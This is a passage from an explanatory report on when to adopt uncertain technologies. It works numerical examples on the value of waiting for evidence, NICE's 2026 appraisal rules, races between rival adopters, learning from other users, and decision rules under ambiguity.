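These rounded percentages are based on the assumptions that approval would prevent the trial, that the same number of patients need treatment in each of ten years, and that the discount rate is 3.5%. The same assumptions reproduce the published results.

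A trial with an 80% chance of reporting in two years is therefore a reason to refuse the drug at a threshold of £30,000. A price cut that lowers the total cost of treatment by 3% would be just enough for approval. It would lower the ratio to £23,753 per QALY and raise the net gain per patient from 0.032 to 0.040. It would also lower the value of perfect information from 0.032 to 0.025, because approval would be less likely to be a mistake. If the maker kept its price, it would have to supply enough evidence to reduce the value of perfect information to 0.020.

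Under Claxton's original rule, a maker has no reason to cut its price or gather more evidence. It can set a price that puts the drug's cost-effectiveness ratio just below the threshold, so that the health service gains almost nothing from early access, and it needs no more evidence than the drug's licence requires. Griffin and colleagues regard the better incentives as a main advantage of their rule. But Towse and Fenwick (2021) point out in *It takes two to tango* that a maker confident in its drug may resist a permanent price cut. Such a company might prefer a trial followed by a higher price.

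### Adopting with a trial, adopting without one, or delaying

So far the choice has been between approving the drug and protecting the trial. Sometimes a health service can do both. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compare three options for a treatment that looks worthwhile on uncertain evidence:

- adopt it without a trial,
- adopt it and run a trial,
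- delay the decision and run a trial.

For the city's chemical, the three options are worth 4.75, 9.25 and 6.75 before subtracting the cost of the study. Adopting with a trial is by far the best, provided that the laboratory can still find untreated streets and that stopping is free.

If stopping costs money, the trial is worth less to a city that has already adopted the chemical. If stopping costs £5 million next year, the trial adds 3.4 to the value of adopting instead of 4.5, because the city has to pay to act on bad news. At £20 million or more it adds nothing, because the city would keep using the chemical even if it knew it to be harmful. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) describes how these costs make reversal the best choice less often and reduce the gain when it is. In medicine, reversal can mean paying to retrain staff, replace equipment and spread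 the new advice, and changing advice often also damages credibility.

Health economists had already borrowed the value of waiting from investment theory. *Incorporating option values into the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (Palmer and Smith, 1999), for example, considers a programme whose benefits become known after a year, much as the city's laboratory reports after a year. But doubts about a drug usually last until somebody collects more evidence, so Eckermann and Willan measure the value of delay by the expected value of the information a study would provide (the EVSI). If adoption is irreversible, delaying it to run a trial is better than adopting without one when the EVSI exceeds the cost of the trial plus the benefit that patients miss while they wait.

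Towse and Fenwick sort the choices by calculating whether the drug is good value on present evidence and whether more research is worth its cost.

| | More research is worth its cost | More research is not worth its cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good value on present evidence | Approve, on condition that research continues | Approve |
| Poor value on present evidence | Use only in research | Refuse |

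At a threshold of £30,000, the drug in the ovarian cancer example belongs in the top left cell, which is approval with further research. If research can't continue after approval, that option isn't available, and Griffin and colleagues would restrict the drug to research even though it is expected to be good value. Towse and Fenwick accept that this can be right, but they would approve the drug and collect evidence alongside its use if patients stood to lose a lot by waiting.

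### Patients who need the drug now

Refusal leaves people who are already ill without a drug that will probably help them. At a threshold of £30,000, the health service as a whole loses about 12 days of full health for each patient who has to wait, but the patient loses ten weeks on average. The difference goes to other patients, whose care the drug would have displaced. Nobody can identify those patients, or the later ones who will benefit from the trial, so they are unlikely to campaign, while cancer patients and drug companies can.

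Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that refusing such a drug is hard to defend, and argue that an agency needs an explicit calculation of the lost evidence to justify it. Their rule counts everyone's health equally, apart from discounting. Someone who thinks a health service owes more to people who are ill today would refuse such drugs less often. Some patients can still get the drug by enrolling in the trial, which softens the refusal a little.

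The pressure has grown because regulators now license promising drugs faster and on less evidence. Towse and Fenwick cite studies showing that health systems agree to pay for a smaller share of these drugs, so patients question the point of licensing them faster.

### Guessing whether the trial will happen

An agency that doesn't run trials can only guess at r, a and the reporting date. Uncertainty about the chance of a trial does little harm in itself, because the rule is linear in r and a and an official can use the average. Uncertainty about the date has some effect, because discounting makes the calculation nonlinear in the date.

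It is much worse for the agency to be wrong on average about whether trials will take place. If it refuses the drug for the sake of a trial that nobody runs, patients go without the treatment and nobody learns anything. The agency could limit this loss by setting a date by which the trial must have started and approving the drug if it hasn't. An agency that funds research itself doesn't have to guess whether the trial will take place. It compares the trial's value with its cost and approves the drug if the trial isn't worth paying for.

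Because V is the value of perfect information, the rule also overstates what any real trial is worth. A drug that passes the rule should therefore get approval, but a drug that fails it may deserve approval too. Griffin and colleagues calculate how much a trial must be worth to justify refusing the drug. At a threshold of £30,000, perfect information is worth £990 per patient. If the trial is certain to take place and is two years away, it must be worth more than £286 per patient, and a well-designed trial of reasonable size probably would be. If it has an 80% chance of taking place and is three years away, it must be worth more than £855. Only a very large trial is likely to be worth that much, so the health service should probably approve the drug.

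The case for waiting also depends on what kind of evidence is still missing. Approval is likely to prevent a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance and gives the most reliable measure of how much better a drug is than the older treatment. Doctors can study patients' quality of life with or without approval, so the health service loses little evidence by approving a drug if most of the remaining doubt is about quality of life. Rare or slow side effects may come to light sooner after approval, through learning by use, which favours approving the drug.

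The rule may also understate the loss. A trial of today's drug also helps doctors judge its later rivals and its use for other illnesses, and Griffin and colleagues leave those benefits out.

### NICE's rules in 2026

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) must fund. Under its manual (NICE 2022, last updated in March 2026), a committee normally recommends a treatment estimated to cost less than £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, unless it doubts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the committee gives more weight to how certain the estimate is, to benefits that QALYs miss and to health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case.

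NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year until April 2026. In the written answer *Prescription Drugs*, the health minister, Merron (2026), told Parliament that the government had agreed to raise it as part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expects the increase to add three to five a year. The pharmaceutical industry's trade body estimates that about 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate does not measure the care that other patients will lose.

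NICE says in its manual that the right limit is the value of the care that a new treatment displaces, but admits that it doesn't have the information to calculate this. A limit agreed in trade talks could easily be higher than that value. If it is, the rule in *Dangerous omissions* will overstate the gain from early access. Manufacturers may also raise their prices to match the new range, which would again use up the gain. Even the new upper limit of £35,000 is below the £39,000 in the ovarian cancer illustration, although the cost estimates behind that illustration are about twenty years old.

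The estimate of QALYs can also change. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new method of scoring quality of life. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the industry's trade body, warns that the new method could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them.

If a NICE committee isn't satisfied with the evidence, it can recommend that a treatment be used only in research. NICE now words this as "more research is needed", and the NHS doesn't have to fund the treatment. Before choosing this option, the committee considers the value of further evidence, how likely the research is to take place and report, how long it will take, and whether recommending the treatment would make the research harder to carry out. These are nearly the same quantities as V, r, N₁ and a. The committee then uses judgement, rather than the formula, to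 weigh the benefits to current patients against the benefits of better evidence to current and future patients.

For medicines, the committee can instead recommend managed access, which resembles Eckermann and Willan's option of adopting with a trial. Patients get the medicine for a limited period while the NHS and the company collect evidence. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being good value at the agreed price, and it must be possible to collect the evidence within five years. The NHS pays a temporary price from a dedicated fund, then NICE evaluates the medicine again. If NICE decides against it, new patients can no longer get it. Agreeing these terms in advance reduces the cost of reversing the adoption.

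The scheme began mainly with the Cancer Drugs Fund, which the NHS relaunched in 2016, and has since spread to other treatments. *NICE's new methods* criticises this expansion and NICE's greater tolerance of uncertainty about treatments for rare diseases and for children, and about "innovative and complex" technologies. Critics warn that the NHS may now pay for treatments that NICE would once have rejected. According to Towse and Fenwick, some health systems also worry that such schemes encourage companies to collect less evidence before launch.

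Managed access is worthwhile only if the evidence it produces can change the decision, and there is reason to doubt that it does. NICE's methods team found that when committees re-evaluate a medicine from the Cancer Drugs Fund, they rarely update the economic model with the data hospitals routinely collect on its patients, even where this may have been feasible (NICE background paper). Griffin and colleagues had predicted one cause in *Dangerous omissions*. The data show how long patients on the drug live, but without a comparable group on the older treatment, they can't show how much longer the drug helped them live.

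The case for managed access is stronger when a randomised trial has already enrolled its patients and only longer follow-up is needed to measure survival. Approval can no longer discourage anyone from joining that trial, although patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug and make its effect on survival harder to measure. If the trial hasn't started, a committee that chooses managed access risks discouraging patients from enrolling and losing the evidence it is waiting for.

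## Waiting while rivals and other users decide

So far this report has treated each city, firm or health service as deciding alone. Most adopters decide alongside others, who can change the value of waiting. Waiting is less valuable when a rival may take the gains that a firm hoped to collect later, and more valuable when another user may try the technology and show everyone whether it is safe.

Suppose a firm, rather than a city, faces the payoffs of the permanent coating, with a laboratory due to report in a year. Adopting now is worth 4.75 and waiting is worth 6.75, so waiting is better only if a rival would take less than about 30% of the later gains.

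| Share of later gains the rival would take | Highest probability of harm at which to adopt now |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

Even with an aggressive rival, the firm should not go past one third, because above that the coating loses money on average. *Real Options and Preemption Under Incomplete Information* reaches a similar result for investments whose value fluctuates. The best moment to invest can lie anywhere between the break-even point and the point at which a monopolist would invest, depending on how much the firm fears being beaten. If a monopolist would wait for a value of 200 before paying a cost of 100, a firm with a rival could be right to invest at any value from 100 to 200.

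### Races to adopt first

Suppose two firms can each install a machine that is certain to work. While only one firm has the machine, that firm earns 5 a year from it. Once both have it, each earns 1 a year until the machines wear out in year 15. The price is 36 today, falls to 26, 18, 12, 8 and 6 over the next five years, and stays at 6.

Ignoring discounting, the second firm to install should do so in year 5, because until then each year of delay saves it at least 2 on the price and loses it only 1 in earnings. Its profit is 10 − 6 = 4. The first firm's profit depends on when it installs.

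| Year the first firm installs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |

Each firm would like to go first in year 3. But a firm that expects its rival to install in year 3 does better to install in year 2, and a rival that expects this does better to install in year 1. Neither firm has a reason to install even earlier, because going first in year 1 earns 4, the same as going second. If the firms could commit to their dates in advance, they would earn 12 in total instead of 8.

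Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved that with two firms, the threat of being beaten equalises the gains from adopting first and second. This doesn't hold in general for three or more firms. They also found that if going first brings only a small advantage, both firms may wait and adopt together later. A firm that doubts its rival's ability to innovate has less reason to hurry, and Hoppe reports that such doubts slow the race.

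Evidence that firms race to adopt is mixed. A study of when American dailies bought offset presses between 1964 and 1967 found that where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy, which suggests that competition had sped up purchases. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered. Firm size and expectations about prices mattered more.

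The prospect of a better technology also weakens the race to adopt. In Azevedo and Paxson's *Rivalry with Market, Technical and Technological Uncertainty*, a follower who thinks a better technology may arrive soon becomes much less sensitive to the leader's head start.

### When it pays to go second

Now suppose the machine works with a probability of only 0.7, and that the first firm to install it shows everybody whether it does. The second firm buys only if the machine works, so it expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The first firm does best by installing in year 4, when it expects 0.7 × 15 − 8 = 2.5, so each firm would rather the other went first. If the machine had a 90% chance of working, the first firm would expect 6 from installing in year 3 and the second would expect 3.6, so they would race again. The firms switch from waiting to racing when the probability rises above about 73%.

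Hoppe found the same switch in a general model, where firms race to adopt when success is likely and wait for each other when it is less likely. A small fall in the chance of success can leave both firms better off, because it ends a race that was using up their profits.

According to Hoppe, Golder and Tellis studied 50 markets and found that late movers were more successful on average and that almost half of the pioneers did not survive. Earlier studies had made pioneers look more successful by leaving out those that did not survive. The firms in these studies were launching products rather than adopting a technology with an unknown harm, and some late movers won by making a better product. So the failure rate shows that going first is risky, but not how much of the risk a rival could have learned about by watching.

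### Two cities watching each other

Free evidence causes the most trouble when someone must use the technology to produce it. Suppose two cities can each apply a removable coating that has a 0.4 probability of being harmful. If either city uses it, both will learn of any harm.

Coating now is worth 3.4 whatever the neighbour does, the same as for a city on its own. A city that waits while its neighbour coats avoids the expected first-year loss of 2 and gets 5.4. If both wait, neither learns anything, and next year coating still looks like a bad bet, so both get nothing.

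| | Neighbour coats | Neighbour holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coat now | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Hold back | 5.4 | 0 |

A city would hold back if it knew that its neighbour would coat, and would coat if it knew that its neighbour would hold back. The two cities could settle into an arrangement where one coats first and the other watches, but the payoffs don't determine which city goes first.

If the cities are alike and can't agree, the remaining equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither city can improve on alone) is for each to coat with some probability q. Holding back is then worth 5.4q to its neighbour, and coating is worth 3.4. The neighbour will leave its own choice to chance only if the two are worth the same, so 5.4q = 3.4, and q is 0.63. The probability that neither city coats is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, although either would coat at once if it were alone. There is also a 40% chance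 that both coat and one of them takes the risk unnecessarily.

Each city expects 3.4 from this, the same as it would with no neighbour. Evidence from a neighbour brings them no benefit on average, because the risk that nobody provides it cancels the gain from watching.

One might expect a larger group to be more likely to include somebody who goes first. In this game it is less likely.

| Number of cities | Chance that each one coats | Average number that coat | Chance that nobody does |
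| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 37% |

The problem arises only in a middle range of probabilities. Below one third, coating pays for itself in the first year, so neither city gains by waiting. Above about 0.49, a city would not coat in the first year even if it were the only city.

### Reading other people's choices

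Someone waiting to adopt a technology may see only that others have adopted it, not how it went. Those choices are still informative, because the adopters presumably had reasons for them. Chamley and Gale (1994) studied this case in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*. In their model, each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and the true state of the world, so players have no reason to race, and they watch each other only to learn.

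Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. Each of two firms asks its own engineers, who recommend a good technology 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. A firm that adopts the technology gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad. If a firm's engineers recommend the technology, the firm is 80% sure that it is good and expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 by adopting it.

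Adopting is worth 8.2 if the other firm's engineers also recommend the technology, and loses 5 if they don't. The firm therefore has a reason to wait a period and see whether the other firm adopts. If next period's payoffs are discounted by a factor of 0.9, adopting now and waiting are equally good when each firm with a recommendation adopts immediately 79% of the time.

If neither firm moves, each takes the other's inaction as bad news, and the expected value of adopting drops below zero. Both then give up for good, even if both sets of engineers were in favour. The chance that neither firm adopts a good technology is 13%, compared with 4% if each had followed its engineers' advice.

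Chamley and Gale found that as the number of players grows, the rate of investment eventually stops rising, and extra players only add to those who wait. With very many players, a period of little investment is followed by either a surge or a collapse. When players can react to each other very quickly, the game ends almost at once and investment may collapse through herding, in which players copy others' choices instead of acting on their own evidence. Investment does not collapse in this way when players react more slowly.

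Ohio State University's lecture notes *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"* point out that with many patient players, almost nobody makes an unprofitable investment, because players don't invest until they are nearly sure it is profitable. But they may give up on a profitable one. This is reassuring if the main worry is an unknown harm, but the model has no harms that only use could reveal, so its players can become nearly sure without anyone having been hurt.

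### Competing sellers

A buyer's reason to wait also depends on what the sellers will charge later. In *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait*, Cabral and Dezső (2006) consider two sellers with rival designs, each of which may improve. The buyer can choose only one design, and its licence covers all later versions.

Suppose two designs are each worth 10 today, and each has an even chance of being worth 30 next year. Price competition between identical designs drives the price to zero, so a buyer who commits to one now gets it free and can expect 20 from it. A buyer who waits will see which designs have improved, but if only one has, its seller will charge 20 for the difference, leaving the buyer with 10. The buyer also gets 10 if neither improves, and gets the full 30 only if both do, which has a probability of one quarter. Waiting is therefore worth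 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15.

The buyer should therefore commit now, although waiting would be better for the buyer and sellers combined. There is a three-quarters chance that at least one design will improve, and a buyer who waited to choose would get a design worth 25 on average. But the buyer can't trust the seller who gets ahead to share the extra value, and so has no reason to wait for it.

A third seller can give the buyer a reason to wait again. The chance that at least two designs improve rises from one quarter to one half, and a single leader must keep its price low enough that the buyer doesn't wait for the others to catch up. Even so, Cabral and Dezső show that the buyer never waits longer than is best for everyone and sometimes doesn't wait long enough.

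Binding promises about future prices would solve the problem, but only if both sellers make them. Paying the buyer to wait also wouldn't be worthwhile for one seller alone, because the rival might end up making the sale.

The uncertainty in this model is about which design will be better. Every version is worth having and none has hidden harms, so the result does not support rushing into a technology that may be dangerous. Sellers can also affect when evidence about harm arrives. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that decides how often to publish results on the performance and safety of its AI. The company may do best to publish nothing for a short, announced period before a major release.

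### What farmers do

Some of the best field evidence on learning from other users comes from farming, where neighbours can see each other's crops. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) tracked a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds reached Indian farms. They found that not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to planting them, and that this barrier shrank as farmers gained experience. Farmers earned more from the seeds if they had grown them before, and also if their neighbours had.

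Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers didn't fully take into account what their own planting would teach the rest of the village. This is a milder form of the cities' problem. A farmer can try the seeds on one field, so a village usually gets some trials, but fewer than would be best for it.

Bandiera and Rasul (2006), in *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique*, compared farmers' decisions to grow sunflowers, a new crop for them, with the choices of their family and friends. Farmers were more likely to adopt if a few people in their network had done so, but less likely if many had. Farmers who already knew more about the crop paid less attention to other people's choices.

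We would expect this rise and fall if both forces in the cities' game were at work. A few adopters make the crop less risky, but when there are many, a farmer can learn nearly everything by watching them and has little reason to risk a field this season. Other explanations are possible, such as a fear that too many growers would push the price down. Neither study was an experiment, and friends tend to resemble each other in ways that researchers can't measure, so their similar choices may not come from learning.

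### Getting somebody to go first

The simplest remedy is to pay the first user. In the game with two cities, one city could agree to coat now in return for £1 million from the other. Each would then expect 4.4 instead of 3.4, and one of them would certainly try the coating. The payment should depend on the first city measuring its water and publishing the results, because the other city is paying for that evidence.

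Payment also makes possible some trials that no city would run alone. At a probability of harm of 0.55, the city that goes first loses 2.45 on average, while a city that watches gains 4.05, so both are better off if the watching city pays the first any amount between those two figures. A group of ten cities gains overall from having one go first as long as the probability is below about 0.83. But each city would prefer the others to pay, so the payment may have to come from a national government.

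Hoppe describes a model in which a firm sets a low initial price for a new product so that buyers gain experience with it faster. This works if the firm expects that experience to be favorable, but a firm that suspects its product is harmful would prefer that nobody investigate it.

Sharing the cost of a pilot is often cheaper than paying for a whole city to try the technology. If the probability of harm were 0.4, and a pilot on a fifth of one city's pipes were enough to reveal any harm, the pilot would cost ten cities an expected £40,000 each. Every city would know next year whether to go ahead.

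The result helps the cities that didn't take part only if it applies to them, though. The coating might be safe in one city's water but react with another's more acidic water. If the neighbour's result has less than a 63% chance of applying, watching is worth less than 3.4, and each city should coat without waiting for the other. Differences between users therefore reduce free-riding, but they also make shared evidence less useful. A good shared trial would include several kinds of water.

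Another remedy is staggered adoption, in which users agree on an order. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, study two firms that can each gather evidence or wait for the other to do so. Total value is highest when the firms take different roles, even though they start out alike. A sensible order begins with the user who loses least by going first. A city with leakier pipes, which would save 14 a year instead of 10, expects to gain 2 in the first year even at a probability of 0.4. It would go first without being paid, and the others could reasonably wait for it.

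Helping people to learn can also work after the first trials. In *Experimental Evidence on Adoption and Impact of the System of Rice Intensification*, Barrett, Islam and colleagues (2021) randomly varied how much training farmers in Bangladesh, and the farmers around them, received in a new way of growing rice. More exposure, direct or through others, made farmers considerably more likely to adopt the method and keep using it. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Indian and Mozambican studies that people learn from those around them.

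### When a rival leaves the cost out

A firm can't use evidence from other users if a rival forces it to adopt before that evidence arrives. Suppose two water companies are considering the permanent coating. One leaves the possible harm out of its calculation, expects a gain of 19, and adopts at once. The other puts the probability of harm at 0.25 and would prefer to wait for the laboratory results. If its rival's head start would reduce its own later gains by more than 30%, it has to adopt now too, so the first company's omission determines when both adopt.

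The pressure is greater if the companies share the harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.4 and the companies' pipes are connected, so that half of the damage from each company's coating falls on the other. The table shows what a company that counts the harm correctly can expect.

| | Rival refuses | Rival adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | −11.4 |
| Adopt | 7.6 | −3.8 |

The careful company is 7.6 better off adopting whatever its rival does, because it keeps the whole gain and bears only half of the damage it causes. But if both adopt, each loses 3.8. Two companies that counted the harm would therefore gain by agreeing not to adopt, if each could check on the other. A company that left out the harm won't sign, because it would expect to lose 19 by doing so.

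Competition can favour the lowest estimate of a harm even when every competitor accounts for it. Suppose three contractors bid to coat the city's pipes, and the winner must pay for any damage. Their other costs are the same, but they put the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45, as the three chemists did. To cover the expected damage, they must add £3 million, £6 million and £13.5 million a year to their bids. The most optimistic contractor wins, but would lose to a fourth that hadn't considered the harm.

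The city can remove this advantage by taking responsibility for the damage and telling the contractors to leave it out of their prices. It then adds its own estimate of £7.5 million a year to every bid for the coating before comparing the bids with the price of the cement lining.

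## Unknowns that cannot be given a probability

Most of the calculations so far have used a 0.25 probability that the coating is harmful. Suppose the city's three chemists won't give a probability, because nobody has exposed the city's water to this compound. The city still has to choose whether to coat its pipes now, wait a year for the laboratory's free answer, or reject the coating.

Even without a probability of harm, the city can rule out refusing the coating, because waiting is never worse. Waiting is worth £9 million if the coating turns out to be harmless and nothing if it is harmful, while refusing is worth nothing in either case. Coating now is better on average than waiting if the probability of harm is below about 0.21, but the city has no evidence on whether it is.

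### Whether to state a number anyway

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises, think the city should state a probability of harm even if its evidence is poor. They argue that its choice will imply one anyway, just as choosing between the coating and the cement did, and that other people can at least check a stated number. Coating now implies a probability below 0.21, and waiting implies one above 0.21.

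This argument is strongest when one decision maker faces several unknowns. Suppose two suspected hazards would each do £30 million of damage a year if real. The city pays £12 million a year to remove one but refuses to pay £3 million a year to remove the other. On average, these choices make sense only if the first hazard has at least a 40% chance of being real and the second has at most a 10% chance. If officials have no reason to think the probabilities differ this much, they are spending the money badly, and they will struggle to notice this without assigning a probability to each hazard.

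Critics reply that a choice reveals only a range of probabilities, and only if the city cares about nothing but the average outcome. A city that waits may think the probability is 0.3 or 0.9, or may just be cautious. The probability is also inferred from the choice, so it can't be a reason for making it.

The critics argue that an invented probability hides ignorance, and their best evidence is how easily such a number changes. Suppose an engineer who knows nothing about the coating lists two outcomes, harmless and harmful, and gives them equal probabilities. The probability of harm is then 0.5, and coating loses £9.5 million on average. An equally ignorant colleague lists four outcomes: all the solvent evaporates, some stays locked in the lining, some leaches out at a harmless level, or some leaches out at a harmful one. Equal probabilities now make the probability of harm 0.25, and coating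 gains £4.75 million on average. The engineers have the same knowledge but reach opposite conclusions about whether the coating is better than bare pipes. In a spreadsheet, either probability would look the same as one based on hundreds of coatings.

Bayesians answer that nobody has to divide probability equally, and that it is a poor method. The engineers could find out how often similar linings have caused trouble, or ask the chemists what odds they would bet at. The engineers can also report how much evidence supports their estimate, which shows how far finding one more harmful coating should change it.

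This is a good answer if something similar has a record, but otherwise the chemists' bets may reflect little more than temperament. Andrews (2025) notes in *Economic Evaluation Under Ambiguity and Structural Uncertainties* that it is sometimes unreasonable to expect a decision maker to form probabilities, because this takes so much information.

### Rules that use no probabilities

Andrews compares rules that a health committee could use when it can't form probabilities. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In 1951 Leonard Savage described minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the outcome of the best option in the same circumstances.

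| | Value if harmless | Value if harmful | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat now | 19 | −38 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Under maximin, waiting and refusing tie because each has a worst outcome of 0, and waiting is the better of the two because it may bring 9. Under minimax regret, waiting is the best choice because its worst regret, 10, is lower than that of any other option.

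If the harm were 15 a year instead of 30, a harmful coating would lose the city 1.9 × 5 = 9.5. That would be the worst regret from coating now, slightly less than the 10 from waiting, so a city that minimises regret would coat its pipes. A city that follows maximin would still wait, and would coat now only if even a harmful coating paid for itself. Andrews shows that a committee using maximin to compare one new treatment with current practice always keeps current practice unless the new treatment is better in every case the committee considers possible, however large the possible gain.

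Under either rule, the city has to judge how bad the harm could be. Minimax regret favours waiting if the damage could exceed about 15.3 a year, so the city needs to know whether it could. If nobody can set a limit on the damage, the worst regret from coating is also unlimited, and a city using minimax regret will wait however good the coating looks. It is easy to defend a limit for valve damage, which can't cost much more than a new valve, but much harder to set one for illness.

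A stranger fault of minimax regret is that a rejected option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the damage is 15 a year, so the city is about to coat its pipes. A contractor then proposes spending the money instead on a plant to clean other cities' water, which would earn 5 if the coating proves harmful and lose 20 if it doesn't. The plant's worst regret is 39, so the city rejects it. But the best possible result if the coating is harmful has risen from 0 to 5, which raises the worst regret from coating to 14.5. The worst regret from waiting is still 10, so the city should now wait.

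The way officials present the figures can also change the choice. Suppose a treatment costs an extra £30,000 per patient and brings either 0.5 or 2 QALYs, and the health service's threshold is £30,000 per QALY. The net benefit is either −£15,000 or £30,000, so a committee will approve the treatment whether it minimises its worst regret or gives the two cases equal probability. If the committee uses the cost per QALY instead, the figures are £60,000 and £15,000, and it will refuse the treatment under both rules. The average, £37,500, is above the threshold, and refusing has the smaller worst regret. Andrews proves that doubts about a treatment's benefits can cause this reversal, but not doubts about its cost or the threshold. Net benefit is the better measure here because it gives the gains and losses in the same units.

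### Ambiguity and the value of waiting

Often a decision maker can defend a range of probabilities but no single figure within it. Economists usually model this kind of ambiguity, also called Knightian uncertainty, by assuming that people judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki use this assumption to study how ambiguity affects a firm that can invest now or later but can't undo the investment.

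They found that more risk raises the value of the opportunity to invest, while more ambiguity lowers it. But both raise the value of waiting, so both make a firm more likely to postpone. The coating shows the same pattern.

| | Coat now | Wait | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability 0.25, damage 30 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 2.0 |
| More risk: probability 0.125, damage 60 | 4.75 | 7.875 | 3.125 |
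| More ambiguity: probability 0.15 to 0.35, damage 30 | −0.95 | 5.85 | 6.8 |

In the bottom row the city uses a probability of 0.35 throughout. Each extra percentage point lowers the value of coating now by £0.57 million, because harm replaces a gain of £19 million with a loss of £38 million. It lowers the value of waiting by only £0.09 million, because a city that waits gives up a possible gain of £9 million but never suffers the harm. Ambiguity therefore makes both options less valuable, but it reduces the value of coating now much more.

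Nishimura and Ozaki find the same when a project's value fluctuates, as in Dixit and Pindyck's investment model. Suppose a factory costs 100, its yearly profit has a volatility of 20%, and the discount rate is 4%. A firm that is sure profits will grow by 2% a year on average should build when yearly profit reaches 6.8. If average growth might be as low as zero, and the firm plans for that, it should wait until yearly profit reaches 8.

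Ambiguity can also make people act sooner. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004; journal version 2011) shows that the effect depends on whether acting ends the ambiguity. In the paper's example, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half each period. The investor values next period's money at a fifth of today's. If rises and falls are equally likely, the investor should wait for two rises and invest at a value of 225. If the chance of a rise might be only a quarter, an investor who plans for the worst should invest after one rise, at 150, because the profit from investing is known and only the chance of a second rise is in doubt.

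The city would be in that position if it knew that today's coating was harmless and worth 19, but wasn't sure whether a better one worth 28.5 would appear next year. If the chance is 30%, waiting is worth 19.7. If the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, a city that plans for 10% values waiting at 18.0, so it coats now. Ambiguity about a technology's successor therefore favours adopting, unlike ambiguity about the technology's harms, which favours waiting.

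A Bayesian would object that planning for the worst probability still means inventing a number, since the city in the table acts exactly as though the probability of harm were 0.35. The worst probability also depends on the decision. A department deciding whether to coat would use 0.35, but another deciding whether to insure against the harm would use 0.15, because that makes the insurance look least worthwhile.

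Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, had laboratory volunteers decide when to take a payoff that grew steadily but might vanish at any time. Because the size of the payoff was certain, theory predicts that people who dislike ambiguity should take it sooner when the chance of losing it is more ambiguous, but the volunteers waited longer. Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found what theory predicts among company executives, who held their stock options longer when share prices were more volatile and cashed them in earlier when ambiguity was greater. The executives had real money at stake, but the researchers had to estimate the ambiguity they faced, whereas the laboratory researchers controlled it.

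### Harms that nobody has thought of

All the rules above require a list of possible outcomes, and under ignorance that list is incomplete. Roy and Zeckhauser stress that the omission matters most when the missing outcomes are very large, and they give the 2008 financial crisis as an example.

Waiting is a weak defence against such a harm, because a laboratory can't find a chemical it never tests for. A year's delay helps only if somebody measures things without knowing in advance which will matter. For example, health officials could track every common illness in a district with coated pipes and compare the rates with those in the rest of the city.

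Such a search produces many false alarms. If officials track 100 illnesses, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, about five will look unusual even if the coating is harmless. Officials would need to repeat the comparison in another district before acting, so broad monitoring takes longer than testing for a known hazard.

Reversible designs are useful because they also limit harms that nobody has foreseen. If the city can strip a coating, it can stop any further damage from it, whatever the cause, as long as someone notices the harm. Using the earlier figures, a coating that the city can strip for free after a year is worth 9.25 if the first year's use reveals any harm, compared with 4.75 for a permanent one. The city could therefore give up as much as £2.7 million of the £10 million yearly saving to get a removable coating. That sum accounts only for the known harm, so protection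 against unknown harms is an additional benefit.

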